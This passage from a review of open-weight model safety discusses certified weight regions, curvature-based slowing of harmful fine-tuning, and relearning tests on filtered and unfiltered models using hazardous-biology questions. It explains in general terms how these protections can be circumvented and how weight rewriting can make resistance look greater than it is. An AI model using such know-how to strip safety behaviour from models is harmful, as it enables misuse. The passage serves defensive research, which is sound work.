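The developer could publish the certified region with the model. A box has a lower and an upper limit for every weight, so including it would roughly triple the download size. Users who want to preserve the model's safety behaviour could then keep their fine-tuning inside the box. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that such guarantees could support terms of use for people who fine-tune a model. These terms would depend on users choosing to comply. A developer can enforce the limit only if customers fine-tune on its servers and never receive the weights.

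For released models, researchers have therefore looked for a different guarantee, that harmful training will at least take a long time. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, studied this as a question about the number of training steps. In the simplest case they consider, where the loss curves upwards in every direction, the number of steps that the best standard method needs to guarantee a given loss grows in proportion to

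distance to the target weights × √(largest curvature of the loss)

A trained model's weights are usually close to weights that perform well on a new task, and attempts to move them further away have proved ineffective. Weights that suit a harmful task may be close too, so limiting how far the weights can move may not keep the model safe.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues therefore increase the curvature without changing the model's outputs. Training then has to take much smaller steps, until the updates are too small to have any numerical effect. They prove that this slows training by people who aren't trying to get around the protection, which could prevent some accidental loss of safety behaviour. They also prove that someone who knows enough about the method can restore fast training with an overhead that grows only linearly with the size of the model. This limit applies to a broad class of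 methods that work by slowing training, including their own.

The other 2026 result concerns models that never received harmful information or had it removed. As described earlier, Rosati and colleagues showed that how fast such a model relearns the information depends on how its weights are written. A guarantee based on information alone must hold for every way of writing the weights, so it can guarantee no more resistance than the version that relearns fastest has. A model trained without a harmful data set also keeps knowledge from permitted data that may help with the same task.

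They tested this on two existing models with 6.9 billion weights, one trained on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. They fine-tuned both on questions about hazardous biology, with three runs for each setting. The unfiltered model first reached 60% accuracy on its training questions after a median of 125 updates, compared with 150 for the filtered one. Rewriting the unfiltered model's weights without changing its outputs slowed it to 225 updates, which made it appear more resistant than the filtered model even though nothing had been removed from it.

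A model can therefore look protected in a relearning test because of how its weights happen to be written. Rosati and colleagues define a certificate of resistance as a minimum number of updates for a stated set of training methods, which may include changes to the weights before training begins. A developer who relies on such a certificate has to argue that the set includes every method a determined person would try, because the certificate doesn't cover other methods.
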